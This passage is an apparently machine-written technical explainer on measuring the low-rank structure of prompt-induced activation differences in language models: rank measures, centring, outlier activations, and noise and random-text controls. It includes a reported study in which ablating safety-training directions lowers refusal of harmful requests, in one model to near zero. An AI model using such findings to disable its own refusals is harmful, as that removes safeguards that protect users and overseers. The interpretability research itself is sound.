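# Low-rank structure in the activation changes that prompts cause in language models

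## What an activation difference is and how its dimensions are counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector (a list of numbers). A series of layers then revises these vectors, and the last layer produces the prediction. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They depend on the preceding text, so the same question produces different activations when a different instruction comes before it. Researchers call the change in activations low-rank when a handful of directions accounts for most of it, rather than the thousands of unrelated directions that are possible in principle.

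If a few directions account for most of what a prompt does, engineers can monitor, cancel or imitate its effect by handling a few numbers per token. Activation steering already relies on this idea. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains, steering adds a scaled vector to the activations during a run to bring out or suppress a behaviour, and a common way to find the vector is to subtract the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. However, the same set of differences can come out as twelve-dimensional or nearly eighty-dimensional, depending on whether a single subtraction is made before counting.

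### From two prompts to a matrix

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of fixed length d for each token (d is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta). Each layer in turn computes an update and adds it to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. Tokens influence one another through attention, which carries information only from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, so an instruction at the start of a text can affect every token after it.

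The instruction is often a system prompt, a block of text before the user's input that sets the model's persona, safety rules, output format or field of expertise. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared twenty system prompts, including "You are a kindergarten teacher. Explain everything simply."

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. We run the model once on the question alone and once with the kindergarten-teacher prompt in front of it, and store the activations from both runs. At one layer and one token of the question, say "blue", we take the vector from the run with the prompt and subtract the vector from the run without it. The result is an activation difference, a vector of d numbers. The added prompt shifts the question to later positions in the sequence, so we match the two vectors by question token, not by position. The prompt's own tokens have no counterpart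 in the other run, so we leave them out.

Repeating the subtraction for more tokens or questions and stacking the results as rows gives the difference matrix E, with n rows and d columns. Usama and Chang use one row for each token of a single query. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, takes one vector per input, at the last token of the prompt, and writes the vectors as columns. This doesn't affect the analysis, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. Nakamura's differences are between a base model and its safety-trained version, so they come from training rather than from a prompt, but their dimensions are counted in the same way.

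A toy case with three dimensions and four inputs is enough to show everything that can go wrong:

```
E =   3   1   0
      3  -1   0
      3   0   1
      3   0  -1
```

The prompt moves every input by 3 along the first coordinate. Each input also has its own smaller movement, of size 1, along the second or third coordinate.

### Singular values and explained variance

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix E as a product UDVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit-length directions in activation space, D holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and U records how much of each direction each row contains. The first singular direction is the one that maximizes the sum of the rows' squared projections onto it, and this sum equals σ₁². Each later direction maximizes the same sum among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

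That list of singular values is the spectrum. Its squares add up to the sum of all squared entries in E, so each square is a share of a fixed total, and the explained variance of the first k components is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Variance measures spread around an average, so the term "variance" is strictly accurate here only if one first subtracts the average row from each row. Otherwise, the quantity is a share of energy, meaning the summed squared length of the rows.

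In the toy matrix the three columns are perpendicular to one another, so the squared singular values are the columns' squared lengths, 36, 2 and 2, which total 40. The singular values are 6, √2 and √2 (about 1.41). One component explains 90% of the total, two explain 95% and three explain all of it. Because the last two values are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of the second and third coordinates would serve equally well, and there is no unique second direction. Near-ties in real spectra cause a milder version of this problem, because a slight change in the data can rotate the directions a long way.

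### The measures of rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, which is 3 for the toy matrix. This number is of little use for real activations, because small irregularities make almost every singular value non-zero. The usual substitutes discount the small values in different ways. The table applies them to the toy matrix before and after centring (subtracting the mean row).

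| Measure | Formula | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | number of σᵢ above zero | 3 | 2 |
| 95% rank | smallest k whose explained variance is at least 0.95 | 2 | 2 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 2.34 | 2 |
| Entropy rank over squares | the same, with pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² | 1.48 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.23 | 2 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 2 |

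The 95% rank is the easiest measure to explain, but it depends on the threshold. In the toy case, a 90% threshold gives a rank of 1 and a 96% threshold gives a rank of 3. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes such fixed percentages as simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb.

The entropy rank has no threshold. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where numerical optimisers need a quantity that varies smoothly, which an integer rank does not. To compute it, one scales the singular values so that they sum to one, treats them as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread). Roy and Vetterli prove that the result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it reaches the ordinary rank only when all non-zero singular values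 are equal. They also prove that multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change its entropy rank. The other measures in the table share this last property, so a prompt that barely changes the activations can have exactly the same rank as one that changes them a lot. A dimension count should therefore be reported with the size of the change.

Del Giudice shows that the entropy rank over squares, the participation ratio and the stable rank belong to one family. Each is the exponential of an entropy, and they differ in how much extra weight the entropy gives to the largest values. The stable rank gives them so much that it depends only on the total and the first singular value. The stable rank therefore never exceeds the participation ratio, which never exceeds the entropy rank over squares; the toy figures of 1.11, 1.23 and 1.48 follow that order. The entropy rank over plain singular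 values is never lower than the entropy rank over squares, because squaring increases the ratios between values. In the toy example, it turns a ratio of about four to one (6 to 1.41) into eighteen to one (36 to 2).

These gaps remain in large samples. Del Giudice analyzes one dataset of 617,180 American respondents to a personality questionnaire with 30 scales and obtains 17.5 dimensions by entropy, 10.8 by the participation ratio and 4.4 by the formula for the stable rank.

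"Effective rank" has no fixed meaning, so a reported value cannot be interpreted without its formula. Nakamura uses the term for the 95% rank. Usama and Chang use it for the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, following the 2007 definition. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies the 2007 formula to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squares of those of the underlying data matrix. Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank*, a methods page on circuit analysis, squares the singular values explicitly but keeps the name. On the toy matrix, these conventions give values ranging from 1.48 to 2.34.

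### What centring removes

The mean of the four toy rows is (3, 0, 0). This is the mean shift, the part of the change that all inputs share. Centring subtracts it from every row and leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), with singular values √2, √2 and 0. This removes the component that explained 90%, and the two remaining components explain 50% each.

After centring, every measure in the table equals 2. The 95% rank was already 2, but it previously counted the shift and one of the tied directions, and now it counts the two tied directions. The entropy rank falls to 2, and the three measures below it in the table rise to 2. Centring can therefore raise "the rank", lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the formula.

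The total energy of a difference matrix equals n times the squared length of the mean shift, plus the energy that remains after centring. In the toy case, this is 40 = 4 × 9 + 4. The first component must explain at least as large a share of the total as the mean shift does. If the shift were 30 instead of 3, the first component would explain 99.9% and the 95% rank would drop to 1, even though the inputs would differ from one another exactly as before. "Low-rank" would then mean "one large shared shift" and would not describe how the prompt's effect varies from input to input.

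Centring has a large effect in real models. Nakamura gave 200 requests for harmful help to base and safety-trained versions of models from three open families, with identical formatting, and averaged the 95% rank over layers. Centring raised this average from 12.0 to 77.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17.4 to 76.2 for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and from 15.7 to 80.4 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. Nakamura concludes that a single shared direction accounts for most of the measured concentration and that the remainder has many dimensions. It is harder to say whether 78 dimensions is a small number, because 200 inputs allow at most 199 after centring and the spectrum would need to be compared with that of random differences.

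Omitting centring is not necessarily a mistake, because the shared shift that centring removes is often what a researcher wants. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the extreme case in which every difference is the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector perfectly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance around the mean, cannot identify that direction because the differences don't vary.

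The name of a software option can be misleading about whether it keeps the mean shift. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for steering models, offers two variants of PCA for pairs of activations. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and then applies PCA to the pooled vectors. Subtracting the midpoint turns each pair into half the difference and minus half the difference. These average to zero, so the centring inside PCA removes nothing and the mean shift remains as the leading component. On the toy data, Center PCA finds the first coordinate and attributes 90% of the variance to it. If the PCA routine centres its input in the standard way, Diff PCA loses the mean shift and returns an arbitrary direction in the plane of the other two coordinates.

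The cosine between each difference and the average difference is a quick check on how well the shift describes individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots the distribution of these cosines. If they cluster at a high value, the differences point in similar directions, whereas a wide spread means that the directions vary across inputs. In the toy example, the cosine is 0.95 for all four rows.

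### Tokens, prompts and layers

The choice of rows determines what is being measured. Vectors from the last token of the prompt describe the model's state just before it starts to answer. Vectors from every token describe the prompt's effect across the whole input, including positions where the prompt may do something quite different. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives some evidence that position matters for behaviour. Its experiment took a steering vector averaged over the tokens of an answer and removed the component that dominated at the boundary where the model starts to carry out the task. Steering consistently became weaker, so the average had mixed that component with others. Tokens of one query also share their context and resemble one another, so forty tokens provide fewer than forty independent observations.

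The effect of centring depends on the choice of rows. Centring over the tokens of one query removes the shift those tokens share, and centring over many inputs removes the shift all the inputs share. Usama and Chang centre over the tokens of each query, so their rank excludes the shared shift, while Nakamura's main figure includes it. Two papers that report an effective rank for a change in activations can therefore differ in the formula, the rows and the centring.

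When several prompt pairs are stacked in one matrix, centring the whole matrix may not remove each prompt's mean shift. Suppose a second prompt moves the same four toy inputs by −3 along the first coordinate, with the same individual movements as before. The eight rows together have a mean of zero, so centring the whole matrix changes nothing and the first component still explains 90%. This component measures the contrast between the two prompts, and centring each prompt's four rows separately removes it. With twenty prompts, up to twenty different mean shifts can enter the spectrum, so the matrix may have a moderate rank simply because it contains a moderate number of prompts.

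Layers differ at least as much as prompts do. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the principal components needed for 90% of the variance in the activations of words, rather than in differences between prompts. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, whose residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, the count was 835 at the first layer, 1 in the middle and 452 at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding counts were 1,722, 2,051 and 1,119. The middle layer needed the fewest components of the three in Qwen and the most in Llama. A rank from a single layer is therefore weak evidence about the whole model, especially if somebody picked the layer for its result. Steering work normally picks layers this way. The difference-in-means method computes a candidate vector for every layer and token position and then chooses among them.

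### Outlier coordinates

A middle layer that needs only one component out of 1,536 is suspicious, because this is what we would expect if a few coordinates with extremely large values dominated the variance. Transformers are known to contain such coordinates. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and van Schijndel first described them in 2021, in the early language model GPT-2. More recent work calls them massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier measurements that individual coordinates can be a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones, mainly on the marker that opens the text and on delimiters.

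Massive activations are also persistent. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces them to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward, and finds their properties highly consistent across inputs. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a failed attempt to prevent them by changing the architecture. The models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the same outlier formed inside that channel during training, in a fixed coordinate on the first token.

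Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove what one such vector does to a spectrum. Let one row of a matrix have squared length M, let the other rows have squared lengths that sum to R, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the average squared cosine between that row and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

With c = M/R, the first component explains at least (c + α)/(c + 1) of the total. The theorem is about the opening token in a matrix of activations, but the algebra doesn't depend on that, so it also applies to a difference matrix. It shows that a component can dominate either because the rows point the same way (large α) or because one row is very large (large M).

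The toy matrix is an example of agreement. For its first row, M is 10, R is 30 and α is about 0.75, which gives a bound of 32.6, while the true value is 36. Adding a fifth row, (0, 0, 100), raises M to 10,000 and R to 40. The first component then points along the third coordinate and explains 99.6% of the total, so the shift that four of the five inputs share is in the remaining 0.4%. Centring does not help, because the leading component then explains more than 99.9%.

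An experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supports the causal side of the argument. In Llama 3 8B, they set to zero the opening token's output from the first layer's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token by itself. The giant value did not form, and the entropy of the spectrum, computed from squared singular values, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. In the intact model it fell to 0.02 bits.

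An outlier with the same value under both prompts cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other. The opening token's activation doesn't depend on later tokens, so if both runs start with the same marker, its activation difference is exactly zero. But an outlier that changes even slightly between prompts can still leave a large difference. A coordinate a thousand times the typical size that changes by 1% contributes a difference ten times the typical activation. And when a prompt is compared with no prompt, on raw text without an opening marker, the first word of the question is at the start of the sequence only in the run without the prompt. If it picks up a massive activation there, the difference matrix gains a row much like (0, 0, 100).

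There are several remedies, and each has a drawback. One can leave out the opening token and the delimiters, or compute the spectrum with and without the largest coordinates and report both. Wei and colleagues scale every row to unit length after centring. Scaling the five toy rows to unit length without centring makes the shared shift the largest component again, at 72%, but discards the information about which inputs the prompt affects most. One can also divide every column by its standard deviation, which Del Giudice discusses as the choice between a correlation and a covariance matrix. No coordinate can then dominate because of its scale, but coordinates that are mostly noise count as much as any other.

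### Three claims that a short spectrum invites

When a spectrum falls off quickly, saying that the prompt "acts through" a few dimensions combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The differences have few dimensions | A spectrum for one prompt pair, with and without centring | One shared shift or one outlier produces the low count |
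| Different prompts share those dimensions | Directions from one prompt, tested on the differences from another | Each prompt has a dominant direction of its own |
| Those dimensions drive behaviour | An intervention that removes or adds them | The direction is large but has no effect on the output |

The claim that a change has few dimensions is the weakest, and it rarely sets one change apart from others. Nakamura computed the same ratio for everyday contrasts such as English against French or questions against statements. The 95% rank was about 0.8 to 1.0% of the model's dimensions, only two to three times the value for safety training, and Nakamura treats low rank as a generic property of concepts that a model represents linearly. Low rank also doesn't show that the mechanism is simple, since a complicated non-linear computation can write its result into a few dimensions. Conversely,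 the rank can be higher than the number of quantities needed to generate the data. The four centred toy rows lie on a circle, so an angle alone is enough to generate them, but every measure gives 2.

Two prompts can each produce a low-rank matrix of activation differences without sharing any directions. For example, one prompt may shift the activations for all inputs along the first coordinate, and another along the second. A shared baseline can also create apparent sharing. If a researcher subtracts the same no-prompt run from the activations under two prompts, any peculiarity of that run appears in both differences. Even if the activations under the two prompts and in the baseline were uncorrelated and equally variable, the differences would have a correlation of one half.

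The claim about behaviour has to be tested by intervention, because the spectrum provides no evidence for it. One such intervention is ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Nakamura ablated the leading directions of the training-induced difference one at a time in the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which normally refused 97% of harmful requests. Refusal fell to 84% without the first direction and to 94% without the third, fourth or fifth. It was 99% without the second, so the direction with the second-largest singular value contributed nothing measurable to refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the direction with the largest singular value also had a large effect on behaviour, and ablating it alone brought refusal close to zero.

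## What random changes look like and which controls to use

After centring, the activation differences from Nakamura's 200 requests had a 95% rank of about 78 in Llama-3.1-8B. To judge whether 78 is small, we need to compare it with the rank of 200 random differences, which depends on the kind of randomness. The simplest kind is isotropic Gaussian noise, in which every entry of the difference matrix is an independent draw with the same variance.

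### The spectrum of pure noise

Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Two hundred noise rows therefore point in 200 nearly perpendicular directions, and their singular values are nearly equal. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, gives the spread that remains. Take n rows and d columns, with n smaller than d, and divide each squared singular value by d times the noise variance. The scaled values then average 1 and lie between

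(1 − √(n/d))² and (1 + √(n/d))².

For n = 200 and d = 4,096, √(n/d) is 0.221 and the limits are 0.607 and 1.491. The 200 values sum to about 200, so the largest one explains 1.49/200, or about 0.75% of the total. The 95% rank is the number of values left after removing the smallest ones that together hold 5% of the energy. Weighted by energy, the values follow a semicircle centred on 1 + n/d, so those below 0.693 hold 5% of the energy. They make up 7.6% of the list, or about 15 of the 200, so the 95% rank of the noise is about 185.

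For the same noise, the other measures of rank are about 199 (entropy rank), 195 (entropy rank over squares), 191 (participation ratio) and 134 (stable rank). A stable rank of 134 from 200 inputs is therefore not evidence of structure.

Centring has the same effect as removing one row, which lowers the noise value for the 95% rank to about 184. Nakamura's 78 is well under half of that, so the differences vary in fewer directions than isotropic noise even without their shared shift. This is weak evidence, because almost any regularity makes data more concentrated than isotropic noise. For example, adding the same vector to every noise row doubles the leading component's share to about 1.5%, even if the vector is only a tenth as long as the row.

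The number of rows has a large effect on the noise values, as the table shows for d = 4,096.

| Noise rows | Share of the largest component | 95% rank | 95% rank divided by 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.0% | 38 | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.75% | 185 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | about 860 | 21% |
| 4,096 | 0.10% | about 2,500 | 61% |

A matrix has at most as many non-zero singular values as it has rows, and centring lowers that limit by one. Whatever the prompt, the activation changes from 40 tokens have a rank of at most 40, which is 1% of the dimensions in a model with 4,000. A claim that a prompt "uses 1% of the dimensions" may therefore only reflect how many inputs the researcher collected. Even with as many rows as dimensions, random noise needs only 61% of the components to reach 95% of the variance. The fair comparison is with noise of the same shape, centred the same way and measured with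 the same formula.

### What each control can rule out

Isotropic noise is the most lenient control. Stricter ones keep more of the real situation and randomise less of it.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise of equal norm, added at the measured layer | The matrix has few rows | The network or its activations impose the structure |
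| Isotropic noise, added at an earlier layer and carried forward | The layers concentrate any change that passes through them | The structure comes from reading extra text of any kind |
| Irrelevant or random text of equal length | Any added text has this effect | Both texts move activations along directions that always vary most |
| Noise with the covariance or spectrum of ordinary activations | Activations vary in few directions anyway | A few unusual inputs dominate |
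| Resampling of the inputs | The gap or the leading directions are accidents of the sample | The structure is repeatable but has nothing to do with this prompt |

When we add noise at the layer where we also measure, its overall strength doesn't affect any measure of rank, but the relative lengths of its rows do. If one row is ten times as long as each of the other 199, it holds a third of the energy. An equal-norm control should therefore give each noise row the length of the real row it replaces. If the real matrix is still more concentrated than this noise, its rows must point in related directions.

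### Noise carried through the layers

The directions of the activation changes can be related because of the prompt or because of the network. We can separate these two causes by injecting isotropic noise at an early layer and measuring the resulting activation differences at later layers.

Let h be a token's activation before a layer and f(h) the update that the layer adds. If the activation changes by a small amount e, the change after the layer is

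e + f(h + e) − f(h) ≈ (I + J)e,

where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of f at h, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Usama and Chang state this approximation in their study of system prompts. Over several layers the factors multiply into a single matrix P. Isotropic noise with variance s² comes out with covariance s²PPᵀ. With enough noise samples for one input, the squared singular values of the difference matrix are therefore proportional to those of P. The noise had no preferred direction when it went in, so any preferred direction at the end comes from the network.

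Small effects compound quickly across layers. If each of thirty layers stretches the same direction by 20% and leaves all other directions unchanged, the total stretch is 1.2³⁰, or about 237, and the energy along that direction grows by a factor of about 56,000. A direction that starts with one part in 4,096 of the energy (0.02%) ends with 93%.

Trained models show a concentration of this order. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three open models, multiplied them, and measured the entropy rank over squares. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer's Jacobian had a rank of about 436, while the product across all layers had a rank of 6.7. In Gemma 4 E4B, which has 42 layers, the full product had a rank of 5.9.

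Fernando and Guitchounts also tested how much of this comes from training, using published training checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B. With its initial random weights, the last layer had a rank of about 4,006 and the full product about 326. After training, the full product had a rank of about 42. They conclude that training creates the bottleneck and describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, although 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. Even the untrained network reduces isotropic noise to less than a tenth of its possible dimensions.

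The thirty-layer example oversimplifies the mechanism. One layer's leading output directions match the next layer's leading input directions no better than chance, so the layers don't all stretch one direction. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's map into its eigenvalues and a remainder through which a change in one direction feeds into others. Deleting the remainder raised the rank of the full product in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling the remainder lowered it to 2.5. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency with a different linear approximation, which freezes a model's non-linear parts at their values for one input. In that approximation, the stable rank of the cumulative map falls steadily with depth.

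These results mean that a low rank alone tells us little about a prompt. If the activation differences at the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B had an entropy rank over squares equal to 7, we could not distinguish the prompt's effect from random noise by rank, because tiny isotropic noise at the input should produce about the same rank there. The control rank also depends on where the noise enters. In this model, it is about 7 for noise injected at the first layer and about 436 for noise injected just before the last.

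However, Fernando and Guitchounts analysed Jacobians and did not inject noise. Their Jacobians come from a single-token context, so they leave out the effect of attention to earlier tokens. There are three further reasons to run the noise experiment instead of inferring its result from a Jacobian.

Each input has its own P, and the stacked differences from many inputs depend on the average of PPᵀ over those inputs. The average of P itself can be misleading. If P multiplies a direction by +3 for one input and by −3 for another, the average response is zero, although the direction is amplified threefold in both cases. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an interpretability tool that averages Jacobians over contexts and token positions. It warns that the singular values of an average can differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians,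 and shows this in four open models. In its analysis, the averaged Jacobian's response to a direction is the product of how strongly the model responds on average, how steady the response is across later tokens, and how consistent it is across contexts. Averaging suppresses a direction that the model amplifies differently in each context, but that direction still contributes fully to the energy of carried-forward noise.

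**Prompts contribute at every layer.** In most current models, the question's tokens start from the same vectors with and without the prompt, so the activation difference is zero before the first layer. It arises as attention brings in information from the prompt's tokens. If b is what attention brings in from other tokens at a given layer, the difference after that layer is approximately (I + J)e + b. A contribution from an early layer becomes concentrated as it passes through the rest of the stack, whereas one from a late layer barely changes. Noise injected only at the first layer will therefore probably end up more concentrated than a prompt's effect, even if the prompt's contributions have no structure. Smaller amounts of noise at every layer, or noise in the vectors of the prompt's own tokens, would match a prompt's effect more closely.

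**Prompts cause large changes.** The Jacobian approximation holds for small changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested larger ones in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced one prompt's activation after the first layer with another's in 50 steps and recorded how far the final activation moved. For dissimilar prompts, it hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and in untrained models the change was close to linear. Weak noise may leave the activation inside one of these stable regions while a prompt pushes it across a boundary, so the noise should be as large as the change the prompt causes.

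Large noise gives all noisy runs a shared shift away from their original activations, even though the noise averages to zero. This happens because most current models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it. If we add perpendicular noise as long as the activation itself, the rescaling shrinks the original content by 29%.

Models can also detect that noise has been added. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the activations of one of two sentences and asked the model which sentence had been perturbed. All eight models they tested could reach at least about 80% accuracy, and most reached 100%. When the prompt contained a single sentence and no noise was added, the models reported a perturbation in at most 12.6% of cases. At the strongest usable noise level,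 most models reported one in at least 95.9% of cases. The noise must therefore have an effect that later layers can detect, and this effect may itself be low-rank.

In the same experiments, Fornasiere and colleagues looked for noise levels that a model detects while still answering at least 95% of simple comprehension questions correctly. The standard deviations ranged from 0.003 to 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.10 to 0.22 for Qwen3-32B, so no absolute noise level suits every model. They added the noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at every layer, so a single injection into the residual stream would need its own calibration.

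No published study appears to directly compare the spectrum of prompt-caused differences with that of noise carried forward through the network. Usama and Chang mention controlled synthetic perturbations only as future work. For now, a low-rank spectrum at a late layer could be what the network would produce from almost any change.

### Random text

Random text reaches the question's tokens through attention at every layer, as a prompt does, so researchers don't have to choose where to add noise. Like any added text, it also moves the question to later positions and takes some attention away from the existing tokens, because attention weights sum to one. These side effects depend on length, so the random text should have the same number of tokens as the prompt.

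The drawback is that random text is not neutral. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) appended a single word to each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana", "giraffe") or toxic to various degrees, with 100 words of each kind. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the question without an added word.

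| Model | Polite word | Random word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −2.2% | −6.9% | −4.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.5% | −22.3% | −20.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −18.6% | −35.7% | −36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.5% | −25.0% | −15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.6% | −10.2% | −9.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +6.0% | −10.0% | +6.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −14.2% | −12.6% | −8.9% |

In six of the seven models, the random word did more damage than the highly toxic one. Part of the effect comes from requiring the models to answer with a single token. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. They did not compute spectra, but a word that changes a model's answers must also change its activations.

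A single random text is therefore a poor baseline, since it is another prompt with its own mean shift. Drawing many random texts and computing a separate spectrum for each is better. Stacking them in one matrix would mix their mean shifts into the spectrum and make the control look high-dimensional. If the real prompt's activation changes have a lower rank than those of all 99 random texts, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 100.

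It also helps to use more than one kind of control text. One option is fluent paragraphs on an unrelated subject, which have normal grammar but different content. Another is to shuffle the prompt's own words, which removes the instruction while keeping the vocabulary. If the shuffled words produce the same spectrum as the original prompt, the low rank has more to do with the vocabulary than with what the prompt tells the model to do.

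### Noise with the shape of ordinary activations

Activations vary much more along some directions than others, even without a prompt change. If two unrelated inputs have independent activations, each with covariance matrix C, the difference between them has covariance 2C, so its spectrum has the same shape as that of the activations. When a few components account for most of the variance, differences between arbitrary texts will therefore look low-rank too. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a single component accounts for 90% of the variance between words, so nearly any difference would seem one-dimensional.

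To build a control with this property, we estimate C from ordinary activations, factor it as LLᵀ, and multiply isotropic noise by L. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) uses this method to inject noise into a trained network. It compares three covariance matrices with the same total variance: the identity, the diagonal of the measured covariance, and the full measured covariance. The diagonal form keeps outlier coordinates but removes correlations between coordinates, so it shows whether a few large coordinates are enough to explain a spectrum.

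*Neural Variability* estimates the covariance C from the differences between activations on modified and unmodified inputs. This would be a mistake in a spectral control, because noise with that covariance has the same spectrum as the measured differences by construction, so the comparison could never distinguish them. For a test of rank, C must come from activations under a single prompt. Instead of using a Gaussian model, we can also subtract activations of randomly paired inputs, which keeps any departure from normality.

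This control and the carried-forward noise control test different properties. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by an averaged Jacobian can explain arbitrarily much or little of the activation variance. A prompt's effect could therefore look ordinary against one control and unusual against the other. The two properties are still related in trained models. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares transformer weight matrices with the predictions of random matrix theory. Where the spectra departed from those predictions, the singular vectors overlapped substantially with the main directions of activation variance.

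A stricter control keeps the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and randomises only the eigenvectors. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used it to test a proposal that distances between concepts should be measured using the covariance of the unembedding matrix. This matrix converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the proposal is right, rescaling activations by the matrix's covariance should make it easier to translate a concept direction from one language into another.

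They extracted concept directions, such as male versus female, from the activations of word pairs. They then translated the directions between languages with a rotation, either directly or after the rescaling, and measured the cosine with the concept direction found in the target language. For the control, they built a fake covariance from the real eigenvalues and random perpendicular directions, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Across 17 models and four language pairs (68 combinations), rescaling with the real covariance beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and rescaling with the fake one did in 51.0%. The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, and a paired test gave p = 0.95.

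Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from spectral regularisation: the rescaling damps high-variance directions regardless of what they represent. With a success rate near 50%, there was also hardly any benefit to explain. The fake covariance is still a useful control, because without it a small gain could have been mistaken for evidence for the geometry. Using the same control on activation differences would show whether a result depends on the particular directions or only on how unequal the eigenvalues are.

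The decomposition also showed that concept vectors lie disproportionately in the low-variance directions of the unembedding covariance. Acharya and colleagues ordered these directions from highest variance to lowest. They had to include directions accounting for 92.6% of the total variance to capture half the energy of an average concept vector, compared with 75.8% for a random vector. This difference held on average over the 17 models, but in Llama-3.2-3B both figures were 77.1%. The result doesn't establish whether concepts lie in the low-variance tail of the activations' own spectrum, because the variance was computed from the unembedding vectors.

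Subtraction alone could produce such a pattern, because the two words of a pair share much of their activation, especially along dominant directions, and the shared part cancels. Acharya and colleagues checked for this with two methods that involve no subtraction. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned directions, and linear classifiers trained to recognise a concept. Both methods again placed concepts in the low-variance tail, although the classifiers failed on Gemma-2-9B, so the comparison for that model depends only on the autoencoder.

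The same cancellation affects prompt-caused differences. The two runs contain the same question, so their activations are strongly correlated and subtracting them removes much of the ordinary variation. Differences between randomly paired inputs keep that variation. A prompt's differences may therefore have a higher rank than this control even when the prompt acts along few directions, so comparing subspaces is more informative than comparing ranks alone.

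### Whether the gap and the subspace recur

Resampling keeps the prompt's effect and changes the inputs, whereas the controls so far replace the effect with something else. A sharp drop between the third and fourth singular values is more convincing if it reappears with other questions and the first three directions span the same subspace each time.

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) build such a check into Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. They run the model on sentences with the same meaning in English and the target language, convert the activations into features learned by an autoencoder, and stack the differences between the two languages in a matrix with one row per meaning. They compute the entropy rank over squares, rounded up, and the position of the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values, and keep the smaller number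 as the rank r. For example, if the entropy rank is 6.3 and the largest ratio is between the fourth and fifth values, r is 4.

To test stability, they draw new samples of the meanings with replacement, a procedure known as the bootstrap, and recompute the subspace each time. For two samples with projection matrices P₁ and P₂ (here P₁ is the matrix that projects a vector onto the first subspace), the agreement is

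tr(P₁P₂)/r.

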